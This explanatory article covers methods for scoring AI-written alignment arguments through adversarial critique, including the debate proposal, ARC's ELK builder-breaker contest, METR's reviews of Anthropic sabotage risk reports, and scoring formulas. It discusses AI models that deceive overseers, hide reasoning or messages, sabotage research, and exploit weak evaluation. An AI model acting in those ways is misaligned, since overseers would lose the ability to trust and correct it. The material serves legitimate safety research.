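# Scoring AI-generated alignment arguments by adversarial critique

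## Why arguments about alignment are scored by attack

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including systems too capable for people to check step by step. Some of its results come from experiments and a few from mathematical proof. Much of the rest consists of arguments, for example that a certain danger is real or that a certain way of training a model would avoid it. AI systems can now write such arguments in bulk, and someone has to decide which to rely on. One way is to score them by adversarial critique. Critics, who may be people or AI systems, attack an argument in set rounds, and its score depends on whether it still stands afterward.

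Suppose an AI system argues that a developer should train a model only on tasks that last a few minutes and reward it after each one. According to the argument, deceiving the people in charge helps only a model with goals that extend far beyond the current task, and this training never rewards such goals, so it will not produce a deceptive model.

A researcher could train small models this way and look for deception, but the argument is about much more capable models that nobody has built. A capable deceiver would also behave well while people were watching. Nobody can prove the claim either, because "goal" has no agreed formal definition here. But a reader can look for a flaw in the argument. For example, the model might pick up a long-range goal by accident from the human text it learned from earlier, and do well on the short tasks because good results keep it in use. If that could happen,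 the argument fails as it stands.

The *author* is the person or AI system, or the pair of them, that produces and defends the argument. In this example, the author is the AI system. The *critic* is the reader who looks for flaws. A *judge*, also a person or an AI system, decides whether the critique succeeds. A *critique round* consists of an attack, an optional reply or repair by the author, and a judgement. A flaw is *decisive* if granting it defeats the argument's main conclusion. The accidental long-range goal would be decisive, while the vagueness of "a few minutes" probably would not be. An argument *survives* if the judge finds that no critique has shown a decisive flaw.

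No published study appears to have scored AI-written alignment arguments by adversarial critique and then checked the scores against the truth. Most of the evidence about the method comes from code, logic and expert-rated philosophical arguments, and it's an open question how much of it applies to alignment arguments.

### Work that people check by thinking about it

The example is a *conceptual argument*, an argument about a question that has no accessible true answer and no agreed method for settling it. The definition follows Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, who add that people can still make progress on such questions by weighing arguments. A question can be difficult without being conceptual. Mathematicians haven't solved the Riemann hypothesis, but they agree on what would settle it, whereas there is no such agreement about whether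 people have free will.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people check it. At one end is research judged by whether a number goes up or down, such as a model's error in predicting text. Some alignment work can be checked this way. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on AI agents that devised training methods against ten known failures. The methods were scored on benchmarks. They contrast this work with tasks where, as Bowkis and colleagues argued the same year, flawed human judgement lets an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed.

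The next group is what Carlsmith calls normal science. Its questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was worth running and what its result means, but people can use further experiments and sometimes formal methods to help answer them. He thinks humans have a good record of evaluating this kind of work, and he puts a lot of alignment research in this group. In conceptual research, people have neither experiments nor formal methods to help them. They think, argue and come to a view, and they get no later result that would show whether they were right. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include threat models, overall strategies, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and proposals that nobody can test yet.

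Carlsmith expects conceptual alignment research to be harder to automate safely because its output is harder to evaluate. Developers train AI systems directly on some evaluation of their output, or at least use one to see whether the last change helped. If the evaluation is poor, training can reward work that exploits the check or flatters the assessor's opinions, or the assessor may not know how to judge the output at all. People disagree widely and for a long time about philosophy, futurism and politics, which Carlsmith takes as a sign that thinking about a question is a fairly weak check on the answer. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it is unclear whose judgement an automated researcher should match.

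When a colleague hands over an argument, the reader usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so the reader has to judge the argument more on its content. This is even more necessary if the system might be sabotaging the work on purpose.

In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objected that Carlsmith underrates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. His definition partly answers this. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because it made predictions that people could test. The objection still has some force, since scientists have to choose between ideas long before the data come in. If they do that well, people may be better at judging ideas than the record of philosophy suggests. Carlsmith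 worries specifically about evaluating conceptual work, and he says it is not yet clear that automating it will be much harder in practice. He finds current AI systems decent at philosophy and notes that conceptual work has no slow experiments to wait for.

### Why judge the objection and leave the conclusion open

Scoring by attack assumes that, on philosophical questions, evaluating an argument is easier and less subjective than evaluating the final conclusion. Cooper and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and they think evaluation is easier still when the argument comes with its context, meaning the claims and considerations already raised.

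Their example is utilitarianism, roughly the moral theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. If Alice proposes it, Bob might reply that people's moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences, as in the cases about diverting a runaway trolley, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them. If she has said that she means her theory only for finite cases, the objection about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant. The objection about intuitions is more central to the theory, but it will always depend on intuition. Bob can make the one about infinity very hard to dispute. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism could agree on these assessments of Bob's objections.

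Cooper and colleagues admit that the premise is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence comes mostly from philosophy, where few large debates have ever ended but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and where textbooks mainly teach arguments. This supports a slightly weaker claim than a judge needs, because two philosophers can agree that an objection is important and still disagree about whether it succeeds, which is what a judge in a critique round has to decide. The premise is still applied in practice, for instance in the collection of expert-rated arguments that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* to test how well AI models judge objections.

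Even if the premise holds, attacking an argument may not settle whether its conclusion is true. The training method in the opening example might be safe for a reason the author never thought of, in which case a critic who refutes the argument has shown nothing about the method. A flawed argument can also survive, because the premise concerns only the judge's task, and an objection that is easy to judge once made can be very hard to come up with.

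### Debate

The idea of having one AI system attack another's answers so that a person can judge them goes back to a proposal from OpenAI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the limits of human supervision. A person can show the system how to do some tasks, and can only recognise a good result in others. In still harder tasks, the answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, but a second system could point them out. Since an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, somebody has to be able to answer it, and that answer can be challenged in turn.

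"AI Safety via Debate" describes a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of dispute the agents chose, not a full comparison of the two places. If both agents are strong players, each will have picked the best move available, so this one line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

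Irving and colleagues made the idea more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can do only quick checks, *q* the question, *x* an answer and *y* an attack on *x*.

| Who takes part | What the judge's verdict can establish |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | H(*q*) |
| Judge and author | there is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) |
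| Judge, author and critic | there is an *x* such that for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) |

Each added turn lets the same limited judge settle harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The bottom row of the table is very close to what survival should mean, which is that the judge still accepts the argument whatever the critic does. But the condition must hold "for every *y*", and actual critics try only a few attacks.

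Irving and colleagues stress that these results are analogies. Their proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits with known labels, and nobody had to follow an argument in words. The judge was a program that saw only the pixels the two agents chose to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reviews later tests with text and reports mixed results for debate.

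Debate was meant mainly as a way of training AI systems, with two rival answers in play. Scoring by critique takes over the roles and uses them to test a finished piece of work, which may have no rival. (Carlsmith, as it happens, lists the debate paper among his examples of conceptual alignment research.)

### The builder and the breaker

Three years later Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper, was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation whose working method is closer to scoring single arguments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and picks its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would produce a reassuring picture because a thief has tampered with the camera. The prediction model must in some sense contain that information, since it predicts the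 faked picture correctly. The problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really going on.

Their research takes the form of a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who tries to describe a case where it fails. A round runs like this, with the report's first proposal as the example:

1. The builder proposes a method: train the reporter on questions easy enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones.
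2. The breaker proposes a test case: the prediction model and the people both reason with networks of linked probabilities, but the two networks differ.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce, one that translates the model's information into human terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, one that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.
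5. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the case is inconsistent or implausible.

The breaker wins here because the two reporters give the same answers on easy questions, so the training data cannot be used to distinguish them. The builder then proposes having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and supply the correct answers afterwards. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons as well as the best-informed human could. This reporter answers every training question correctly but still misses any tampering that relies on facts no human knows.

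Christiano and colleagues rule out a proposal if it fails in even one case, however unlikely. They chose this standard because they want methods that keep working as AI systems grow more capable, and they fear that a method suited to current systems could break down with little warning. The standard also makes judging easier, because a single exception refutes a claim that a method works in every case. Most alignment arguments claim only that a method will *probably* work. A critic can't refute that claim just by describing a strange possible world, because the judge still has to ask how likely that world is.

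In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to outsiders, who now wrote the proposals while ARC criticized and judged them. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) required an entry to handle every counterexample ARC had published so far, but not to solve the problem. A proposal earned $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it. It could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and found it promising enough, or if breaking it took a new idea.

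The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. Many of the decisions depended on how much a counterexample had to assume. Several entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI system. ARC objected that the reporter could then hide messages in its choice of words, which it considered nearly always possible, and gave these entries honourable mentions. Other entrants found ways to prevent this. ARC could break their proposals only by imagining messages hidden in facts the questions left open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded those entries prizes.

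The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", with slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. One entrant protested in the comments that the counterexample ARC had filed against his type of proposal did not apply to his. Someone from ARC replied that they had misremembered the proposal and might have misunderstood it, and offered a new counterexample to the proposal as they now understood it. The entrant did not accept that one either. The many broken proposals also did not settle the underlying question, and Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, still put the chance of a full solution at perhaps one in three.

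Under the contest's rules, once ARC had posted a new counterexample, later entries had to answer it as well. The same proposal could therefore win a prize one week and fail the next because somebody had thought of a new attack in between. ARC's stated aim was a method for which its researchers "can't think of any counterexamples, despite trying hard", a standard that depends on the researchers at least as much as on the method. When an AI-written argument survives its critique rounds, it is similarly unclear whether the score measures the argument or the critics.

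## How a critique round is run and scored

To tell whether a score reflects the argument or the critics, a reader needs to know which text the critics attacked, how hard they tried and how the judge ruled on each attack. Alignment research doesn't seem to have a standard procedure for this. Experiments with AI debate and outside reviews of one AI company's safety claims suggest a procedure like the following:

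1. The organiser freezes the text, gives it a version number and lists its claims, including the main conclusion.
2. The organiser chooses the critics, gives each a budget of hours or tokens, and announces a rule for when to stop.
3. Each critic works alone and submits critiques, each aimed at a claim on the list.
4. The judge decides whether each critique succeeds and, if it does, whether the flaw is decisive.
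5. The author replies to the critiques or repairs the text, and the judge confirms or changes the verdicts.
6. Critics attack the reply or the new version. The organiser also resubmits the old critiques, since a repair can reopen a flaw that an earlier version had dealt with.
7. The organiser stops when the announced rule applies, and publishes every version with its verdicts.

Steps 3 to 5 make up one critique round, and step 6 begins the next.

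Arcadia Alignment, a research group that tests AI debate on programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, tells its AI critics to pick the strongest one to three flaws and to be specific. For a program, that means quoting the faulty code and, if possible, giving an input on which it fails. For an alignment argument, the equivalent would be describing a specific case, such as a model that picks up a long-range goal from the human text in its training data. The limit of three keeps a critic from overwhelming the judge with objections. It also forbids critics from conceding that a solution is correct, so the judge can't treat the existence of a critique as evidence of a flaw. The critic would have objected to a perfect solution too.

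To save money, Arcadia Alignment had its critics write without thinking privately first. They often claimed several flaws and then found each claim mistaken before reaching a real flaw, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them. An organiser can avoid this by letting critics draft privately and submit only the final critique, with the drafting counted against their budget.

### Three records

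Three published records show parts of this procedure applied to alignment work. None includes the whole procedure, and none is known to concern an argument that an AI system came up with.

In December 2023 the website AI-Plans held a contest in which people critiqued published alignment papers. The papers included one on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, and one on Constitutional AI, where a model learns from another model's feedback based on written principles. The judges did not see the critics' names. Most judges gave each critique separate marks out of 10 for accuracy and communication. Some critics rated from 0 to 100 how important their own point would be if it were true. It is unclear how long each critic worked.

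The results consist of critiques and judges' reviews, so they rank the critics but don't establish whether any paper withstood criticism. The judges disagreed a great deal. Three judges gave one critique of the paper on weak labels accuracy marks of 9, 7 and 4. A fourth, Nate Soares, gave it 2 out of 10 overall because he found it superficial and thought it missed the key criticisms. With a panel of two, the result would have depended heavily on which two judges the organiser asked.

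*Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (Cox, 2026) used AI models to criticise Cox's own proposal, Viral Collaborative Wisdom, which treats alignment as a relationship that people and AI systems build through dialogue. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o took turns defending the proposal as proposer and criticising it as responder, in six pairings. Each pair exchanged twelve messages over six turns, and Cox recorded all 72 messages, about 577,000 characters. A separate instance of Claude wrote 36 assessments, which Cox also recorded, rating such things as the quality of the arguments and the honesty of both sides.

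Cox reports that the models' objections differed and concludes that using several models as critics is better than using one. Claude's objection was about how to distinguish an AI system with real moral commitments from one that had learned to simulate them. The pattern for the other two is less clear. Cox's abstract attributes worries about scale to Gemini and worries about bias to GPT-4o, but the results quote an objection about bias from Gemini and one about scale from GPT-4o. Each model was the responder in only two conversations, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

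Cox's experiment had no verdict. The proposer could add new mechanisms during the conversation, and in the last turn both models looked for common ground and listed their remaining disagreements. Claude also assessed four conversations it had taken part in. To check the assessments, Cox gave one excerpt to three instances of Claude, and all three picked out the same main dynamic. That shows the assessments are consistent, though three copies of a model could easily share a mistake.

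The fullest records come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several reports by the AI company Anthropic on the risks of its Claude models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models in use in summer 2025 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. A small METR team received a draft on 20 August and worked with Anthropic on it until late October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, asked for details on five points and interviewed one employee.

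One of those questions led Anthropic to correct a claim. It had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A critic with only the public text could not have found this, so the record should include what information the critics had access to, as well as the hours they spent.

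Anthropic argues in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 that this model, too, poses no significant risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the draft on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and returned a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR graded fifteen claims, in most cases by whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether its reasoning supported the claim and whether METR agreed. It also graded each issue it found. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a significant one casts real doubt on a claim without affecting that conclusion, and a critical one probably affects it. METR found no critical issues.

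As far as the records show, people did the reviewing. METR describes a small team, comments in a shared document and a joint Slack channel, and mentions no AI help. Bowman and colleagues are named human authors, but it is unclear whether Anthropic used Claude to draft any of these reports. Anthropic did use AI to produce some of the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 graded some of the tests of Opus 4.6, and a language model scanned training environments for incentives to seek power. The scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, so Anthropic had people do a basic check of those. METR recommended using several different models for such scans and having people verify the results.

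Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 reviews, though METR hopes to limit this power in future to removing sensitive details. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If authors can decide whether a round takes place or is made public, the published scores will tend to come from arguments that did well. An organiser can reduce this problem by announcing each round before it begins.

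### Why the claim list matters

Take the argument that a developer can avoid deceptive models by training only on short tasks. A claim list for it might read:

1. Deceiving the people in charge helps only a model with goals that extend far beyond its current task.
2. Training on tasks of a few minutes, with a reward after each one, never rewards such goals.
3. A model acquires only goals that its training rewards.
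4. Therefore, a model trained this way will not deceive the people in charge.

The author stated the first two claims and the conclusion. The third claim is missing from the original text, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, and the objection about an accidental long-range goal is directed at it. Without the list, the author could reply that this claim isn't in the text.

A list also exposes vague wording. In the pilot report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex tasks". METR objected that the claim didn't specify which tasks it meant, and suggested stating it in terms of how long a task takes. Its reviewers thought that deciding to conceal a bad goal might be simple enough to fall outside the claim. If a critic had shown the model hiding its reasoning on some task, Anthropic could have said that the task was not complex.

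METR made a similar complaint about the report on Opus 4.6. It asked Anthropic to say which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as claims that a test could disprove. It also noted that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. METR dropped the first issue after the March revision, but still found few testable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

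An author can also respond to an objection by weakening the claim. For example, the author arguing for short tasks might answer the objection about accidental goals by saying that the claim was only ever that such training doesn't *encourage* deception. The original claim implies this weaker one, so anything that refutes the weaker claim also refutes the original. The weaker claim can therefore never have more sound refutations, which makes it easier to defend. An author who keeps weakening a claim ends up with something like "training affects how models behave", which would survive any number of critics but be useless.

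For this reason, survival needs to be scored against the claim as it stood at the start of the round. If the author replaces a listed claim with a weaker one, the organiser can record the original as refuted and enter the weaker claim as a new version with its own score. The judge can also note how useful the new conclusion would be if true. For example, a developer choosing a training method learns little from the claim that short tasks do not encourage deception, since the model may become deceptive anyway.

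Whoever writes the list of claims can influence the result. An author may leave out the weakest step, and a critic may word a claim more strongly than the author meant it. In its review of another Anthropic report, METR picked the claims itself to represent the main parts of the argument, and noted that some paraphrased or merged several sentences. A reasonable compromise is for the critics to draft the list and the author to correct it before the first attack.

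That review also shows why the conclusion and the support for it need separate entries. Anthropic had argued that a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very unlikely. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with that conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because people had used the model publicly for months without any credible report that it had automated much of a dangerous field. On METR's scale, an issue is critical only if it makes METR disagree with the key conclusion, so the review contains no critical issues. METR says that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

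Anthropic's argument therefore survives if the list has a single entry for the conclusion. If the list also contains the claim that the report's evidence is enough to establish the conclusion, that claim fails. The second verdict is the relevant one for scoring an author's work, because otherwise an author can get a good score by picking a conclusion the judge already believes.

### Replies, repairs and when to stop

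A reply defends the text as it is, while a repair changes it. Arcadia Alignment allows only replies. The AI author must answer the critic's points one by one and may not rewrite the solution, so the score applies to one fixed text. METR accepts both repairs and private answers. It downgraded or removed several issues with the report on Opus 4.6 after Anthropic sent it information that isn't in the report. Readers who have only the public text can't judge those answers, but METR marks each issue it resolved this way.

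After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue concerned Anthropic's claim that its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for its results, and METR pointed out that such goals could also come from earlier stages of training. In its second review, METR moved from mostly agreeing with the claim to agreeing with it. It remained uncertain about another claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

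METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the report as originally received. That version is the right one to score if the aim is to find out how well an author argues, because a repaired text is partly the critics' work. Someone deciding whether to rely on the argument will care more about the last version. In the review on automated research, METR removed the issues it expected Anthropic to fix in the next version, and said it would publish a further review if the changes affected its opinion.

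A drop in the number of issues can overstate how much a revised text has improved. METR had two weeks for its first review of the report on Opus 4.6. It received the revised report on 3 March and sent out the updated review the next day, and it describes the changes as mostly subtractive. This is a sensible way to check whether Anthropic had fixed the known problems, but the reviewers could hardly have searched the new text for new ones in one day. In the longer review of the pilot report, the count fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 minor and 3 significant, and some of the remaining issues had not been in earlier versions of the review.

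A judge can also introduce bias by reconsidering only some verdicts. Anthropic, for example, asked 16 of its employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five gave answers suggesting it might. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR also thought that following up only with these employees could push answers towards low risk, although the summaries it saw gave no sign of strong pressure in this case.

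If the author replies only to successful critiques and the judge reconsiders only those verdicts, the argument's score can go up but never down. To correct for this, the organiser can let critics answer the replies and let some of the critics who failed rework their objections and try again.

The stopping rule needs to be public before the first critique because each side would otherwise stop when it suited them. An author would stop as soon as the argument had survived a few critiques, while a determined critic would continue until one succeeded, which would eventually happen even if the argument were sound. If the judge wrongly accepts one in 20 critiques of a sound argument, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refutation after 20 critiques is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

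An organiser might stop at the first decisive flaw, after ten critiques in a row without one, or when the budget runs out, whichever comes first. Ten failures in a row are limited evidence that an argument is sound, because even if each critique had a one in ten chance of succeeding, all ten would fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The organiser therefore has to report the number of critiques with the result, and anyone comparing two arguments needs to check that both had about the same budget.

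### Turning verdicts into scores

The simplest score is the share of critiques survived:

share = number of critiques that failed ÷ number of critiques submitted

An argument that withstands 19 of 20 critiques scores 95%, even if the remaining critique shows that the argument's conclusion doesn't follow. Weak critics raise this score, and so does a critic who submits the same weak objection five times. The score mainly makes sense when each critique comes from a different critic and the critics are similarly skilled.

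Another method takes account of how much damage each critique does. The judge rates its centrality, which is how much the argument depends on the point under attack, and its strength, which is how well the attack succeeds. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is

penalty = sum over all critiques of (centrality × strength)

The penalty is centrality multiplied by strength, so even a devastating attack on a side remark barely lowers the score. Marks from the AI-Plans contest roughly correspond to these two ratings. One critic objected to a training method that looks for a Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice) because some equilibria are bad for everyone involved. The critic rated the importance of this point at 30 out of 100, and one judge gave the critique 4 out of 10 for accuracy. If importance stands in for centrality and accuracy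 for strength, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Adding up the penalties still lets many trivial objections outweigh a serious one. Ten critiques with centrality 0.2 and strength 0.5 give a total penalty of 1.0, while a single critique with 0.9 for both gives 0.81. An organiser who cares about decisive flaws could instead use only the largest penalty, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.81 in the second.

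The remaining scores based on single critiques use the judge's credence. Let J(*a*, *c*) be how likely the judge thinks it, from 0 to 1, that argument *a* is sound after reading critique *c*. A human judge can simply state a number. Arcadia Alignment's AI judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether a solution is correct, and the researchers take the probability the model gives to "yes" and divide it by the combined probability of the two answers. The score after the worst critique is

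worst case = min over *c* of J(*a*, *c*)

In Arcadia Alignment's idealised version of debate, the author looks for the answer that maximises this score. If the author may reply, the judge's credence also depends on the reply *r*, and the score becomes the minimum over *c* of the maximum over *r* of J(*a*, *c*, *r*). This version of the score is closest to the definition of survival.

Because the worst critique found depends on how many critics tried, it helps to estimate what the result would be for a given number of attempts. Suppose there is a pool of *M* critiques, sorted from the most damaging to the least, so that J₁ is the lowest credence. Someone draws *m* of them at random and may draw the same one more than once. The probability that critique number *k* is the most damaging one drawn is

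pₖ = ((*M* − *k* + 1)/*M*)^*m* − ((*M* − *k*)/*M*)^*m*

The first term is the chance that no critique drawn is worse than critique *k*, and the second is the chance that all of them are milder than *k*. The expected value of J for the worst of *m* critiques is then the sum of pₖJₖ over the whole pool. Arcadia Alignment uses this calculation to vary the critic's effort without generating new critiques.

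These scores treat each critique separately, but critiques and replies can depend on each other. A graph can show this, with a node for each statement and an arrow for each attack. A common rule accepts a statement if every attack on it comes from a rejected statement, and rejects it if at least one accepted statement attacks it. The argument for training on short tasks gives a chain of four:

1. The argument claims that the training will not produce a deceptive model.
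2. A critic says that the model might pick up a long-range goal from human text.
3. The author replies that training will erase a goal it never rewards.
4. The critic answers that the goal produces good results on the short tasks, so the rewards keep it in use.

Nobody has attacked the fourth statement, so it is accepted. The third is therefore rejected, the second is accepted, and the argument fails. Without the fourth statement, the argument would succeed under the same rule. Two statements that attack only each other remain undecided. The judge still has to decide which arrows belong in the graph, because a reply that misses the point does not count as an attack.

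Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026), in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, score essays in this way with a program that extracts the claims and how they support or attack each other, rates the individual arguments, and computes the probability that the essay successfully defends its main points. An essay passes if the probability is above a set threshold. Rocha and colleagues report that the results agree well with human ratings of argumentative essays. They deliberately ignore facts from outside the text and require rebuttals only to counterarguments that the essay itself contains. An author could therefore avoid rebutting anything by leaving out all the objections, but this wouldn't work in a critique round, because the critics supply the attacks.

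In a pairwise tournament, finally, the judge sees two arguments with their critiques and picks the better one. The organiser repeats this for many pairs and gives each argument a positive number *s*, chosen so that the predicted results fit the actual ones as closely as possible:

probability that *a* beats *b* = *s*(*a*) ÷ (*s*(*a*) + *s*(*b*))

Judges may find it easier to compare two arguments than to score one. But a tournament of such comparisons always produces a winner, even if every argument has a decisive flaw, so it can help choose between arguments but can't establish whether the best one is good enough.

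### More critiques can reverse a ranking

Suppose arguments A and B each have four possible critiques. The judge's credence in A is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 or 0.2, depending on which critique the judge sees. For B, it is 0.6 after three of the critiques and 0.5 after the other. Most critiques of A leave the judge fairly confident in it, but one convinces the judge that it is probably wrong. The critiques of B all leave the judge about equally unsure.

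If each argument faces one random critique, A is ahead, with a mean of 0.65 against 0.575. If the critics find all four critiques and the worst one counts, B is ahead by 0.5 to 0.2. The formula for the expected worst critique gives the values in between:

| Number of critiques drawn | Expected score of A | Expected score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
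| 10 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Every critique in the pool | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The ranking of A and B reverses when a second critique is drawn. The critics find A's serious problem 25% of the time with one draw, 44% with two, and 94% with ten. B's score drops little with more draws because its worst critique is hardly worse than the rest. The ranking also reverses in a tournament. A beats B in three matches out of four when each faces one random critique, but B wins every match when each faces its worst critique.

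The share of critiques an argument survives depends on the credence below which the judge calls it refuted. If that threshold is 0.5, A survives three of the four critiques and B survives all four. If it is 0.65, A still survives three but B survives none. Unlike adding critiques, changing the threshold gives no new information about either argument, so the organiser has to set it before the round.

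Which ranking deserves more trust depends on whether the critique that lowered A's score to 0.2 is correct. If it is, A is unsound, and scoring with a single critique usually fails to show this. If the critique is persuasive but wrong, the worst-case score reflects the judge's biggest mistake. The author's reply can help tell which is the case. If a good reply to that critique raises the judge's credence in A back to 0.75, A's lowest score becomes 0.7 and A is ahead again, unless a critic finds a flaw in the reply.

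## Deciding whether a critique succeeds

A survival score depends on a judge's ruling on each critique, whatever formula the organiser uses. In the AI-Plans contest, the judges disagreed widely about the same critiques.

Much of the evidence on judging critiques of conceptual arguments comes from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the expert-rated collection behind the Conceptual Reasoning Index. It covers subjects including philosophy, decision theory, politics and AI safety. According to an early release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, only a small minority of the items then concerned AI safety or decision theory, though the team planned to add more.

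### The LMCA dataset

Each item has a position, a critique that tries to refute it, and one or more expert ratings of the critique. A position can be a single line or an essay of many pages. The September 2025 paper on the dataset describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded it to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The detailed figures on expert agreement are for the smaller version.

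In that version, Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 of the positions from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. AI models wrote most of the text of another 68. The rest came from philosophy coursework, other datasets and the researchers themselves.

AI models also wrote 478 of the critiques, about half. For some of these, the researchers used models to generate many critiques and had their best AI judges rate them all. They kept critiques on which the judges disagreed and others that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly, then made the final selection by hand. The AI-written critiques are therefore harder to judge than a random sample would be.

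Emery Cooper, a researcher at Redwood Research, rated nearly all the critiques in both versions. Five colleagues rated some of the same critiques in the 2025 version so the team could compare results. The raters can't see who wrote a critique, but they can often tell when it was an AI model. A short position and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so one expert would need roughly two to five hours to judge 20 such critiques of one argument. Some items take more than half an hour each.

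### What the ratings measure

The raters give each critique seven numbers from 0 to 1:

| Rating | Question |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own statements is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what the critique means? |
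| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

A critique's centrality times its strength is the proportion by which it should lower the confidence of a reader who had found the position convincing. Suppose an author argues that X has a 50% chance of being true, that Y independently has a 50% chance, and that either would establish Z. The chance of Z is then 75%. A critique that refutes X completely lowers this to 50%, a drop of one third, so its centrality is 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its centrality is still 1/3 but its strength is 0.5. The chance of Z then falls from 75% to 62.5%, a drop of one sixth, which is 1/3 times 0.5.

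Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on the product of centrality and strength, because it is often unclear how to divide the credit between the two. One position in the dataset recommends approval voting, where voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critic describes a voter who likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If C has no chance of winning, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think strategically. One rater gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are nearly the same, at 0.34 and 0.32.

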